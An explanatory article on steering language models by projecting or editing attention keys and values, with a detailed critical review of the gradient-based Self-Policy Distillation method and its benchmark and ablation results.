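# Steering language models with low-rank directions in keys and values

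## Keys, values, projections and hooks

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to choose the next token. Steering means changing some of these activations as the model writes, which alters its output without changing its trained weights. People have used steering to make models more truthful, to switch refusals on or off, and to keep a model focused on a passage the user has marked. Most steering methods edit the activations that pass from one layer of the model to the next. A smaller and mostly newer group edits vectors called keys and values inside the attention mechanism, often along only a few directions.

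### Attention, followed through one token

Today's language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the result of its computation to a token's vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) writes each layer as two additions, first the attention output and then the output of a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

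Attention is the step at which information moves between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. One head multiplies the (normalised) vector xᵢ of every token by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. The head's output for token i is then

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ) and sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d.

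Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. The sums run only over token i and the tokens before it, because a causal mask blocks the later ones. The exponential-and-divide step is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because the products q · k grow with d. If the entries are independent with variance 1, q · k has variance d. Without the division, a head with large d would tend to put nearly all its weight on one token, and training would stall.

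As an invented example, in the text "Maria sings because she", one head's query for "she" might score 2 against the key of "Maria", 1 against the key of "sings", and 0 against the keys of "because" and "she" itself. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which normalize to weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The head's output is therefore mostly the value of "Maria", with some of the value of "sings". Another learned matrix combines this output with those of the other heads, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream of "she".

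Suppose an edit to the key of "Maria" raises its score from 2 to 3. The weight of "Maria" climbs to 0.81 and the other three weights shrink, although their keys haven't changed. Editing the value of "Maria" instead leaves all four weights as they were and moves the output by 0.61 times the change in the value. For this reason, *PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls keys the routing channel and values the content channel. If an edit changes both, the output gains three terms: the change in weights times the old values, the old weights times the change in values, and the change in weights times the change in values.

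Adding the same vector to every key a query attends to does not change the query's attention weights, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

### The cache, and heads that share it

Because of the causal mask, a token's key and value don't depend on later tokens, so the model can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. When the model produces a new token, it computes a query, a key and a value for that token alone and reads the rest from the cache. A steering edit applied to a key before it is cached therefore affects every later token without further computation. One can also run the prompt through the unmodified model and then edit the cache directly.

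The cache takes a lot of memory. In a layer with G key-value heads of width d, it holds 2TGd numbers for a text of T tokens (*Grouped Value Attention*, 2026). In the original design, every query head had its own keys and values. Ainslie (2023) proposed grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one key-value head, and reported that it came close to the original design in quality and to a model with a single shared key-value head in speed. *Grouped Query Experts* (2026) gives the example of 16 query heads on 8 key-value heads. With heads 128 wide and a text of 1,000 tokens, that halves the cache from about 4.1 million numbers per layer to 2.05 million. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) describes grouped-query attention as "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models.

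In most current open models, several query heads share each key-value head, so an edit to that head's keys can shift the attention of all of them. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Torop and colleagues steer, has four query heads per key-value head. Ge and colleagues therefore compute one set of directions for each key-value head rather than for each query head. DeepSeek's latent attention differs more from standard attention. It caches one compressed vector per token, plus a small part that encodes position, and need not build the full keys during decoding, so a method that edits stored keys would need adapting to work there.

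### Position: why keys rotate and values do not

Apart from the causal mask, nothing in the attention formula depends on the order of the words. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, supplied the order with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call a core component of modern transformers. RoPE splits a key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A pair (k₁, k₂) at position n becomes

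(k₁ cos nθ − k₂ sin nθ, k₁ sin nθ + k₂ cos nθ).

Each pair has its own speed: θᵢ = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d) for the i-th of the d/2 pairs. In a head of width 128 the fastest pair turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, with every token, while the slowest needs some 54,000 tokens for a full circle. If R(n) stands for all these rotations together, the key is kₙ = R(n) W_K xₙ. Queries rotate in the same way, and their product with the keys is

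qₘ · kₙ = (W_Q xₘ)ᵀ R(n − m) W_K xₙ,

in which only the distance n − m between the two tokens appears. The rotation leaves the length of a key unchanged, and RoPE does not touch values at all.

The rotation makes it harder to find a meaningful direction in the keys, because a single direction before the rotation becomes a different direction at every position after it. The usual cache stores rotated keys, as the equations in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) show, so a direction computed from unrotated keys can't be applied to the cache directly. The method's designer has to choose whether to compute the directions before or after the rotation, and then make the edit at the same stage. Values aren't rotated, so they don't require this choice.

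### Directions, subspaces and the singular value decomposition

A direction is a vector u of length one. The component of an activation x along u is (u · x)u, where u · x is the component's signed length. Several directions span a subspace, which is the set of all their linear combinations. The subspace's rank is the number of independent directions needed to span it. If the columns of a matrix U are mutually orthogonal directions, then P = UUᵀ is the projection matrix of their subspace. Px is the part of x inside the subspace, and x − Px is the part orthogonal to it. In a head of width 128, a rank-10 projection reduces each key to a vector that ten numbers can describe.

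Most of the methods that use more than one direction collect vectors from a calibration set, a small set of examples, arrange them as a matrix, and apply the singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD factors any matrix G into UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are two sets of mutually perpendicular directions and Σ holds the singular values, which are non-negative numbers in decreasing order. If each row of G is one vector from the calibration set, the columns of V are directions in the space of those vectors, and each singular value measures how much of the data lies along its direction. The first k directions capture at least as much of the matrix's total squared size as any other k directions.

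That leaves k, the rank, to choose. The usual rule takes the smallest k at which the squared singular values add up to some share of their total, often called the energy:

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) ≥ γ.

If the singular values are 6, 3, 2 and 1, their squares are 36, 9, 4 and 1, and the running shares of their sum are 72%, 90%, 98% and 100%. A threshold of 90% keeps two directions, and 95% keeps three. Ge and colleagues set the rank with such a threshold. Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, keep half of all directions by default and try thresholds of 90% and 95% only for comparison.

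The SVD ranks directions by their size in a matrix, so the top direction is not necessarily the most relevant one. If all the examples share a format, the top direction may well represent that format. The directions it finds therefore depend heavily on what the matrix contains. Hao and colleagues use gradients, which measure how sensitive the correct answer is to each key and value, whereas Ge and colleagues use differences between prompts with a relevant and an irrelevant question.

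### The mean-difference vector

One direction is often enough, and then there is a simpler way to get it. Collect examples that show some behaviour and examples that do not, run the model on both, and record an activation at the last token of each. Subtract the average of the second set from the average of the first:

v = mean(activations with the behaviour) − mean(activations without it).

During generation, the method adds αv to the same activation, where v is the mean-difference steering vector. A positive α promotes the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it, but too large an α degrades the text.

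Steering developed through methods that add vectors of this kind, mostly to the residual stream. According to Torop and colleagues, early work learned the vector by gradient descent, while later researchers more often computed it from recorded activations, most commonly as a mean difference, and added it to the residual stream or to the outputs of attention heads.

### What a hook does

None of this requires changing the model's own code. PyTorch, the library in which most researchers run open models, lets a programmer attach a function to any part of a network. The library calls the function each time that part has produced its output, and if the function returns something, the model carries on with the returned value in place of the original. This is a forward hook. In a typical open model, the following lines replace the keys of one layer with their projection:

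```python
def keep_subspace(module, inputs, output):
    return output @ P

layer = model.model.layers[14].self_attn.k_proj
handle = layer.register_forward_hook(keep_subspace)
# generate text here
handle.remove()
```

The `k_proj` module computes the keys before RoPE rotates them. `P` must be as wide as the concatenated keys of all the layer's key-value heads, unless the function first splits the output into heads. The last line restores the model to its original state.

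A hook that returns nothing only reads. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this distinction between reading and editing in a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used library for serving models to many users. To run faster, vLLM records the model's operations on the graphics processor in advance and replays them as a block. Forward hooks run only with this shortcut off, so the plug-in builds its standard edits into the recording. Its ready-made steering tool edits the hidden states of whole layers, and another tool reads queries and keys. No ready-made tool edits keys or values, so for now users have to write their own.

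### Five operations

The methods differ much more in how they find their directions than in how they use them, and five operations cover nearly all of the uses. The table applies each operation to the vector x = (5, 0), with a rank-one subspace along u = (0.6, 0.8). Since u · x = 3, x has a component of length 3 along u and a component of length 4 perpendicular to it.

| Operation | Formula | Result | Length along u | Length across u |
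|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | (5, 0) | 3 | 4 |
| Add a vector | x + αv, with v = u and α = 3 | (6.8, 2.4) | 6 | 4 |
| Keep only the subspace | Px | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | 0 |
| Amplify the subspace | x + gPx, with g = 1 | (6.8, 2.4) | 6 | 4 |
| Remove the subspace | x − Px | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 | 4 |
| Rescale the whole vector | cx, with c = 2 | (10, 0) | 6 | 8 |

Adding and amplifying give the same result here only because of the numbers chosen. If x is (−5, 0) instead, its part along u is −3. Adding 3u brings that part to 0, while amplifying moves it the opposite way, to −6. If x has no part along u, amplifying leaves it unchanged, but adding still shifts it by 3u. Adding applies the same shift to every token it reaches, while amplifying strengthens whatever part along u a token already has, positive or negative.

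Amplifying part of a key changes its attention score by g(q · Pk)/√d, so, as Ge and colleagues point out, the effect depends on the query. The same edit can make one later token attend more to the edited token and have little or no effect on another. Adding a constant to the attention score would instead affect every query equally.

Keeping only the subspace is the harshest of the five operations when the rank is low, because it deletes everything else in the vector, including whatever the model needed for grammar or for keeping track of the text. Hao and colleagues use this operation, though at half the full rank. Removal deletes the subspace and keeps the rest, which is the same as amplifying with g = −1. Hao and colleagues run it as a control, to see how the model behaves with only the directions their method would discard. Rescaling needs no subspace. Doubling a key doubles its score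 with every query, which raises the positive scores and lowers the negative ones.

How often an edit runs also matters. Projecting a vector a second time changes nothing, because Px already lies in the subspace. But amplifying with g = 1 doubles the chosen part each time, so a hook that mistakenly edited the same cached key at every step would multiply that part by about a thousand within ten tokens.

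## Deriving a subspace from gradients and projecting onto it

In May 2026, Hao and colleagues posted Self-Policy Distillation, a method that uses projection to produce better training text for self-distillation. In self-distillation, a language model answers a set of prompts and then trains on its own answers. Those answers also contain the model's habits of phrasing, formatting and recurring mistakes, so training reinforces these along with the intended skill. Removing wrong answers helps, but requires an outside way to check them. Hao and colleagues instead change the activations while the model writes. They look for the directions in keys and values to which correct answers are most sensitive, delete everything else from the keys and values of two layers, and then train the original model on the resulting text.

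### A loss on the tokens that decide the answer

The usual training loss averages −log p over all the tokens of a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Most of those tokens have little bearing on whether an answer is right. Hao and colleagues therefore take a question together with its correct answer and count only a small set S of token positions:

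L = −(1/|S|) Σ log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), with the sum over t in S.

They call this the correctness-aligned loss. The set S depends on the task:

| Task | Tokens that count | Usual number | Calibration examples | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | The final number | 1–3 | 50 | 7,473 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | The assertions, which test the program | 5–20 | 20 | 464 |
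| Multiple choice (MMLU) | The letter after "Answer:" | 1 | 50 | 2,000 |

Only the calibration examples need correct answers. They make up 0.7% of the training prompts in mathematics, 2.5% in multiple choice and 4.3% in programming.

The text before the counted tokens affects what this loss measures. In GSM8K's reference solutions, the final number usually repeats the result of the last calculation, so a model given the solution can predict the number largely by copying. The directions that matter for copying a number may differ from those that matter for calculating it. For programs, if the assertions come before the program in the calibration text, the causal mask prevents the program's keys and values from affecting the loss, so they provide no information to the method.

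### From gradients to a projection matrix

With the weights frozen, one forward and one backward pass per example give the gradient of L with respect to the key and the value of every token, including tokens outside S:

g_K,t = ∂L/∂Kₜ and g_V,t = ∂L/∂Vₜ.

Each gradient has one entry for every entry of the key or value. If a gradient entry is 3, a tiny increase in the corresponding entry of the key raises the loss by about three times that increase.

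The attention formula shows what these gradients are made of. Write eᵢ for the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output oᵢ. Leaving RoPE aside, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂vⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ eᵢ

∂L/∂kⱼ = (1/√d) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ (eᵢ · vⱼ − eᵢ · oᵢ) qᵢ,

where the sums run over all tokens i that can attend to token j, and over all query heads that share the key. A key's gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the queries that read it. The SVD of many such gradients finds the directions in which those queries mostly lie, with extra weight on queries for which a shift of attention would change the answer.

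This makes deleting key directions less drastic than it sounds. The part of a key that is perpendicular to every query has no effect on attention, so removing it changes nothing. But only some queries contribute to the gradients. In the last layer, a token's output affects only the prediction of the next token, so the only queries that contribute are those at positions just before a token counted in the loss. For a multiple-choice example, that is the single position from which the model predicts the letter. During generation, the hook filters the keys for every query, including queries in the middle of an explanation, which played no part in determining the last layer's subspace. In the middle layer, more queries contribute, because later layers can carry their results forward to the answer.

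Hao and colleagues then stack the gradients of all tokens from all calibration examples into a matrix. Fifty examples of 200 tokens each would give a key matrix G_K with 10,000 rows. The top r right-singular vectors from the SVD of G_K form the columns of Vᵣ, which gives the projection matrix P_K = VᵣVᵣᵀ. The gradients of the values give P_V in the same way. Each of the two layers has its own P_K and P_V, which stay fixed from then on. Hao and colleagues regard the directions with small singular values as noisier and less likely to carry stable information about the skill.

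The rows keep their original size in the matrix, which gives hard examples more weight. The gradient of −log p shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p as p, the probability of the right token, rises. Other things being equal, an example with p = 0.1 has gradients nine times as large as one with p = 0.9, and counts 81 times as much in the SVD because the SVD uses squares. This weighting is defensible because the model has more room to improve on hard examples, but it also means that a few odd or mislabelled examples among 20 could determine much of the subspace. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) applies a similar SVD to the residual stream and avoids the problem by taking gradients of the differences between the answer letters' scores. These gradients don't shrink as the model becomes more confident.

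The mathematics is older than its use in language models. In *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013) wanted to simplify engineering models with hundreds of inputs. They sampled the gradient of a function f at many points and averaged the products ∇f ∇fᵀ into a matrix C. If the rows of G are M such gradients, C is GᵀG/M, so its eigenvectors are the right-singular vectors of G. Each eigenvalue is σ²/M, where σ is the corresponding singular value of G, and equals the mean squared slope of f along its eigenvector. The span of the leading eigenvectors is the active subspace. Their simplest example is exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), which changes only along the direction (0.7, 0.3), so the single number 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ determines its value.

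In that example, deleting the flat direction changes nothing. Constantine and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the eigenvalues of all the dropped directions are zero. If the eigenvalues are small but not zero, the function still varies along those directions, and the error depends on how much it varies.

### The hook, the text it produces and the training

During generation, the hook at each of the two layers replaces the keys and values with

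K̃ = K P_K and Ṽ = V P_V,

where each row of K or V belongs to one token. Attention then proceeds as usual with K̃ and Ṽ. By default Hao and colleagues edit both keys and values, in a middle layer and the last one, and set r to half of the full rank. For every training prompt the hooked model writes one completion, and nobody filters out the wrong ones.

Hao and colleagues then remove the hooks and fine-tune the original model on the prompts and completions for five epochs with LoRA, a low-compute form of training that adds small low-rank matrices to the weights. This stage uses the ordinary next-token loss over the whole text, so the restriction to answer tokens applies only to choosing the directions. The finished model runs without hooks, so its accuracy measures the effect of the steering only indirectly.

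Hao and colleagues report that the extra work lengthens a run by only 0.57%, from 4,200 to 4,224 seconds. Even this increase may be unnecessary. If the hook acts directly on the output of W_K, it has the same effect as replacing W_K with P_K W_K during generation, and one could compute that product once in advance.

### A worked example

Take keys with two entries and suppose that the calibration set yields four gradient rows:

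(3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

Then GᵀG is a diagonal matrix with entries 18 and 2, so the singular values of G are √18 ≈ 4.24 and √2 ≈ 1.41. The top direction is (1, 0), which accounts for 18/20 = 90% of the energy. Keeping half of the full rank here means keeping one direction, so the projection keeps the first entry of every key and sets the second to zero.

The projection changes a token's key from (0.5, 2) to (0.5, 0), so its product with the query (1, 1) falls from 2.5 to 0.5. Suppose the only other token has the key (1, 0), which the projection leaves unchanged and whose product with the query is 1. With the products divided by √d = √2, the softmax gives the first token 74% of the attention before the projection and 41% after it. Most of the query's attention now goes to the other token, although the projection removed only the direction with 10% of the gradient energy.

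### Sensitivity without a sign

A smaller first entry would lower the loss for a token with the gradient (3, 0), while a larger one would lower it for a token with the gradient (−3, 0). The SVD treats the two gradients alike because squaring removes the sign. If both rows were (3, 0), a smaller first entry would lower the loss for both tokens, but GᵀG, the top direction and P would be the same.

So P identifies the directions that matter, but not which way to push along them. The hook works without this information because it only keeps or deletes components. As a result, it can't correct a key whose important component has the wrong sign. That component passes through unchanged, and any improvement has to come from removing the rest of the vector.

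Averaging the gradients would preserve the sign. The rows in the example cancel, so their average is zero, but two rows of (3, 0) would average to (3, 0). *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) describes a variant by Lee that adds the outer product of the average gradient with itself to C. This ranks directions higher when most gradients agree along them, although the projection still has no sign.

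*What Does Activation Steering Control?* compared the part of a mean-difference vector that lay in the gradient subspace for the answer letters with random vectors from the same subspace. The random vectors changed the model's output probabilities by a similar amount overall but steered it much less. This suggests that moving the model toward a particular answer depends on the direction chosen within the subspace as well as on the subspace itself. However, the experiment added vectors to the residual stream, so it doesn't directly test keep-only projection of keys and values.

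### Small changes and large deletions

A gradient describes what happens when an activation changes very slightly, but the hook deletes whole components, however long they are. Suppose the token with the key (0.5, 2) has the gradient (0, −1). To first order, deleting its second entry raises the loss by 2. If its gradient were (3, 0), deleting the first entry would change the loss by only 1.5. The less sensitive direction has the larger effect here because the key extends four times as far along it. The SVD uses only the gradients, so it can't account for how far the keys extend in each direction.

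Methods for compressing the KV cache often choose directions using the keys rather than the gradients. *Don't be so Stief!* (2026) describes a standard method that runs the SVD on the keys and keeps the directions along which they are longest. For keys like (0.5, 2), that is mostly the second entry, which the gradient method discards. Another method in the paper's comparison approximates the products of queries and keys, and so takes account of both. Compression is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas Hao and colleagues want to change it, so the two have good reason to keep different directions. Still, deleting a direction with small gradients is risky if the keys are very long along it.

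Even the first-order estimate can be badly wrong for keys, because of the softmax. Suppose two earlier tokens both contain the answer and a query gives each a score of 4, while a third token without the answer scores 0. The attention weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. A slight change to one of the high scores mostly moves attention between two equally useful tokens, so the gradients on both their keys are tiny. If a projection removes the key components that produce both high scores, all three scores become 0 and each token gets a third of the attention. The share going to the answer tokens drops from 99% to 67%, but the first-order estimate of the drop is less than 4 percentage points.

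*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and proves that it can make the gradient on an attention score nearly vanish while the gradient on the corresponding attention weight remains large. A small key gradient is therefore weak evidence that a key direction is unimportant. The formula for ∂L/∂kⱼ also shows that the gradient is close to zero if token j receives almost no attention or if its value has nearly the same effect on the loss as the head's current output.

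Tests on real models support this. *AtP* (2024) examined attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from a different prompt. The estimates missed many important effects that appeared when the replacement was actually made, especially for keys and queries. *AtP* corrects for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly with the changed key or query and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Hao and colleagues use the plain gradient, without this correction.

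*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α). For a weight of 1%, that is 4.6, well outside the range where a linear approximation of the softmax is accurate. The paper still lists the adequacy of first-order estimates as an open problem.

These problems should affect values less. With the attention weights held fixed, a head's output is linear in its values, so the gradient describes that step exactly, though later layers are not linear. P_V is therefore probably the more trustworthy of the two matrices. Its weakness is that the hook replaces the deleted part with zero. Constantine and colleagues assume inputs centred on zero and, in their best approximation, average the function over the dropped coordinates. A language model's values may not average zero. Because attention weights sum to one, any component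 shared by all the values passes in full into the head's output, and if it lies in a deleted direction, the hook removes it from every output. Replacing the deleted part with its average over the calibration set would avoid that shift. There is precedent for the hook's method, however, as *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* also replaces x with Px.

### Half of full rank

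Hao and colleagues call their subspace low-rank, but this is true only in a loose sense, since it has half of full rank, or 64 directions in a head of width 128. Projecting a vector onto 64 randomly chosen directions would still keep, on average, half of its squared length, or about 71% of its length.

Other methods that use gradient subspaces choose the rank from the data. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) recommends cutting at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, and warns that some functions have no active subspace. For f(x) = ‖x‖² with evenly spread inputs, all the eigenvalues are equal, so there is no good place to cut, but a rule that always keeps half the directions would cut anyway. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* takes the smallest of the ranks 2, 4, 8 and 16 that captures 90% of the gradients on held-out prompts. It starts at 2 because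 the relative scores of three answer letters have only two degrees of freedom. By that reasoning, a loss on a single answer letter might need very few directions in the residual stream just before the answer. The keys and values of a whole text probably need more, since each attention head reads them with its own queries, but there is no particular reason to keep half.

The number of directions is also a poor measure of how much the hook removes. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that the keys within a head differ mainly along a few directions. The projection hardly changes the attention pattern if those directions are in the half it keeps, but if they are in the other half, each query's scores for the keys become nearly equal and attention spreads almost evenly. Determining which case applies would require measuring how much of the keys' variation survives the projection in each head.

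### Rotation and heads

Hao and colleagues do not mention RoPE, so it is unclear whether the hook projects keys before or after the rotation. In the worked example, at a position where RoPE turns the key by 90 degrees, projecting (0.5, 2) first gives (0.5, 0), which RoPE then rotates to (0, 0.5). Rotating first gives (−2, 0.5), which the projection reduces to (−2, 0). A hook after the rotation would therefore keep the first entry of the original key at one position and the second at another. Attention scores would also no longer depend only on the distance between two tokens. The order makes no difference only if the subspace contains both or neither of the entries in each pair that RoPE rotates together.

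It is also unclear whether each key-value head has its own projection matrix. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the experiments, has eight key-value heads of width 128 per layer. Separate matrices would keep 64 directions in every head. A single matrix for the layer would keep 512 of 1,024 directions, and could in principle preserve all of four heads and erase the other four. It could also mix heads. For example, if there are two heads of width one and the kept direction is (1, 1)/√2, the keys (2, 0) become (1, 1), and the second head receives a key component that only the first had computed.

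Hao and colleagues' algorithm loops over layers and over keys and values, but not over heads. That would fit a plain hook on `k_proj`, which acts before the rotation and on all heads together. No public code confirms either detail, so anyone reproducing the method would have to try the variants.

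## What tests of the gradient-derived subspace show

Self-Policy Distillation can change a model's score both through the projection applied while the model writes and through the later training on what it wrote. The headline figures of Hao and colleagues combine the two effects. They report gains of up to 16.3 percentage points over the original model and up to 13 points over other self-distillation methods. Both figures match the smallest model's result on a set of short arithmetic problems, where its score rose from 16.0% to 32.3%, while plain self-training reached 19.3%. Elsewhere the gains are mostly much smaller, and the control experiments suggest that the chosen directions account for only part of them.

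### Models, test sets and sampling error

The main comparison covers five instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. A supplementary test adds Qwen3.5-4B. In each domain, one benchmark supplies the calibration examples, training prompts and a test. Another tests whether the gains transfer.

| Domain | Source benchmark | Test items | Transfer benchmark | Test items |
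|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 100 | SVAMP (short arithmetic word problems) | 100 |
| Programming | MBPP | 257 | CodeAlpaca (general coding instructions) | 100 |
| Question answering | MMLU | 200 | BBH (six difficult reasoning tasks) | 300 |

All the scores are percentages of correct answers except CodeAlpaca's, which measures how improbable a reference answer is under the model, so lower is better. The CodeAlpaca test doesn't run any programs.

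The most useful comparison is with plain self-training, in which the model trains on text it wrote without the hook. Hao and colleagues also compare their method with simple self-distillation (SSD), which excludes unlikely tokens when it samples the training text.

These test sets are small. On 100 questions, the score of a model whose true accuracy is 20% has a standard error of 4 points, and the difference between two models near that level has a standard error of almost 6 points. Testing both models on the same questions usually reduces this somewhat. For the smallest model, Hao and colleagues repeat many experiments with three random seeds. But the original model scores exactly 11.0% on GSM8K with every seed, so the repeats presumably use the same 100 questions. If so, the spread between seeds reflects variation in training but not in the choice of questions.

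### The hook without any training

Testing Qwen2.5-0.5B with the projection switched on and the weights unchanged shows the effect of the hook alone. The table lists these scores next to those after training. The last column averages three seeds, but some of the other scores come from single runs.

| Benchmark | Original model | Hook only | Self-training, no hook | Self-training on hooked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
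| GSM8K | 11.0 | 18.3 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| SVAMP | 16.0 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 32.3 |
| MBPP | 17.0 | 16.3 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| MMLU | 46.0 | 46.5 | 43.0 | 49.7 |
| BBH | 32.7 | 35.3 | 33.7 | 38.1 |

With the hook, the model's GSM8K score rose by about seven questions in 100, but its SVAMP score fell by about one question. SVAMP tests similar skills on simpler problems, so its score should have risen too if the hook had made the model better at arithmetic. The MBPP score fell by about two programs out of 257, and the reference answers in CodeAlpaca became slightly less probable, with the score worsening from 0.683 to 0.705.

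Hao and colleagues' sample outputs suggest how GSM8K scores could rise without better arithmetic. One problem asks how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints on each of three days. The original model correctly computes 3 × 3 × 60 = 540, but then generates a new problem about bacteria and answers that with 400. A scorer that looks for the last number in the text would mark the model wrong. With the hook, the model writes a single solution with a line for the final answer, but it leaves out one of the threes and gets 180, which is wrong. In another example, about a woman who sells duck eggs, the hooked model correctly answers $18, while the original incorrectly answers $49.

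The programs are similarly mixed. The hooked model's program correctly removes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a string, while the original model's removes only the first. The hooked model also gets a volume formula right. But a third program can never return True, because it requires the text to contain a lowercase letter and to consist entirely of capitals. Hao and colleagues conclude that in mathematics the hook mainly makes outputs cleaner and more focused, and does not fix every reasoning error.

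### What the training adds

On SVAMP, the hooked model scores 14.7%, while the model trained on its text scores 32.3%. If the hooked model is about as accurate on the GSM8K training prompts as on the test prompts, the scorer would reject the final answers in about four fifths of the unfiltered training examples. The trained model therefore probably did not improve mainly by copying correct solutions. It may have learned the layout of the text and to stop after the answer. Training on a consistent style might also bring out arithmetic that the model could already do.

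The smallest model doesn't need the hook to improve at programming. Plain self-training raises its MBPP score from 17.0% to 29.0%, slightly higher than the 27.0% it reaches with hooked text. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern, rising from 29.6% to 38.0% with plain self-training and to 37.7% with the hook.

Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, drops from 59.9% to 38.9% on MBPP after plain self-training, but rises to 68.5% after training on hooked text. That rise is 22 more programs out of 257 than the original model solved, or about two standard errors, and is the strongest programming result among the larger models. The 21-point drop is harder to explain. A light fine-tune on 464 of the model's own answers should not destroy that much programming ability, so the training may have reinforced some habit that breaks the test, such as wrapping the code in explanation. If so, the hook would help by keeping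 that habit out of the training text, which is useful but isn't evidence of better programming.

The other results for the larger models are less dramatic:

| Model | GSM8K: original / no hook / hook | SVAMP: original / no hook / hook | MMLU: original / no hook / hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 / 47 / 50 | 72 / 69 / 80 | 65.0 / 72.0 / 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57 / 55 / 58 | 77 / 82 / 84 | 72.5 / 72.5 / 74.0 |
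| Qwen3-4B | 30 / 29 / 33 | 18 / 12 / 19 | 63.0 / 61.0 / 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 / 26 / 40 | 57 / 52 / 56.7 | 60.0 / 62.0 / 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47 / 49 / 51 | 83 / 72 / 87 | 61.0 / 66.5 / 69.0 |

On GSM8K, the benchmark the directions come from, three of these models gain only one question in 100. The two Qwen2.5 models gain more on SVAMP, at 8 and 7 points. Hao and colleagues stress that their method beats the original model in 13 of 15 transfer tests, compared with 7 for plain self-training and 8 for SSD. That count ignores the size of each improvement, so it includes Qwen3-4B's gains of one question in 100 on SVAMP and one in 300 on BBH. Still, the improvements are fairly consistent, and it would be surprising if they were all due to chance.

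### How much the choice of directions matters

To test whether the gradients pick useful directions, Hao and colleagues repeat the procedure on Qwen2.5-0.5B with other subspaces. One control keeps the directions with the smallest singular values (the bottom half), and another keeps the directions the normal method deletes (the complement). With the rank set to half the full rank, these two should be the same subspace. A third control shuffles the calibration set's labels before computing the gradients.

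| Text used for training | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| Written without a hook | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| Top half of the directions | 23.0 | 32.3 |
| Bottom half | 17.0 | 25.0 |
| Complement of the top half | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| Shuffled labels | 15.0 | 20.0 |

Plain self-training accounts for 6.0 of the 12.0 points gained on GSM8K. Projecting onto the rejected half lowers that gain by 0.5 points, using the average of its two scores, and switching to the top half adds 6.5. On SVAMP, the total gain is 16.3 points, with 3.3 from self-training, 5.2 from projecting onto the rejected half, and 7.8 from switching to the top half. By this breakdown, about half of the gain on each benchmark comes from the chosen directions.

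Projecting onto the rejected half may do more damage than an arbitrary projection, though, because it removes the directions to which the correct answers are most sensitive. That would make the top half look better by comparison. The control with shuffled labels avoids this problem because it also keeps the directions with the largest gradients. Compared with that control, correct labels add 8.0 points on GSM8K and 12.3 on SVAMP, or two thirds to three quarters of the gain, and projection with the wrong labels does barely better than plain self-training. This is the best evidence that the method needs correct answers, and that keeping the half with the largest gradients isn't enough by itself. It leaves open what the correct labels contribute, because a wrong final number usually has a low probability, and the gradients that would raise that probability may have little in common with those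 that refine an answer that is already fairly likely.

All these differences are uncertain. The bottom half and the complement should be identical but differ by 1.0 point on both benchmarks, which gives an idea of the noise between runs. The sampling of questions adds more uncertainty than this noise. The top half leads the rejected half by only slightly more than one standard error on each benchmark, and it leads shuffled labels by about one and a half standard errors on GSM8K and two on SVAMP. The two benchmarks agree, but they are not independent confirmations because they test the same trained models.

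### The loss and the number of calibration examples

Another ablation (an experiment that changes one part of a method) computes the gradients from the ordinary loss over the whole text instead of only the tokens that decide the answer. The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B are worse on every benchmark:

| Loss used to find the directions | GSM8K | SVAMP | MBPP | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 13.0 | 24.0 | 11.9 | 48.0 | 35.7 |
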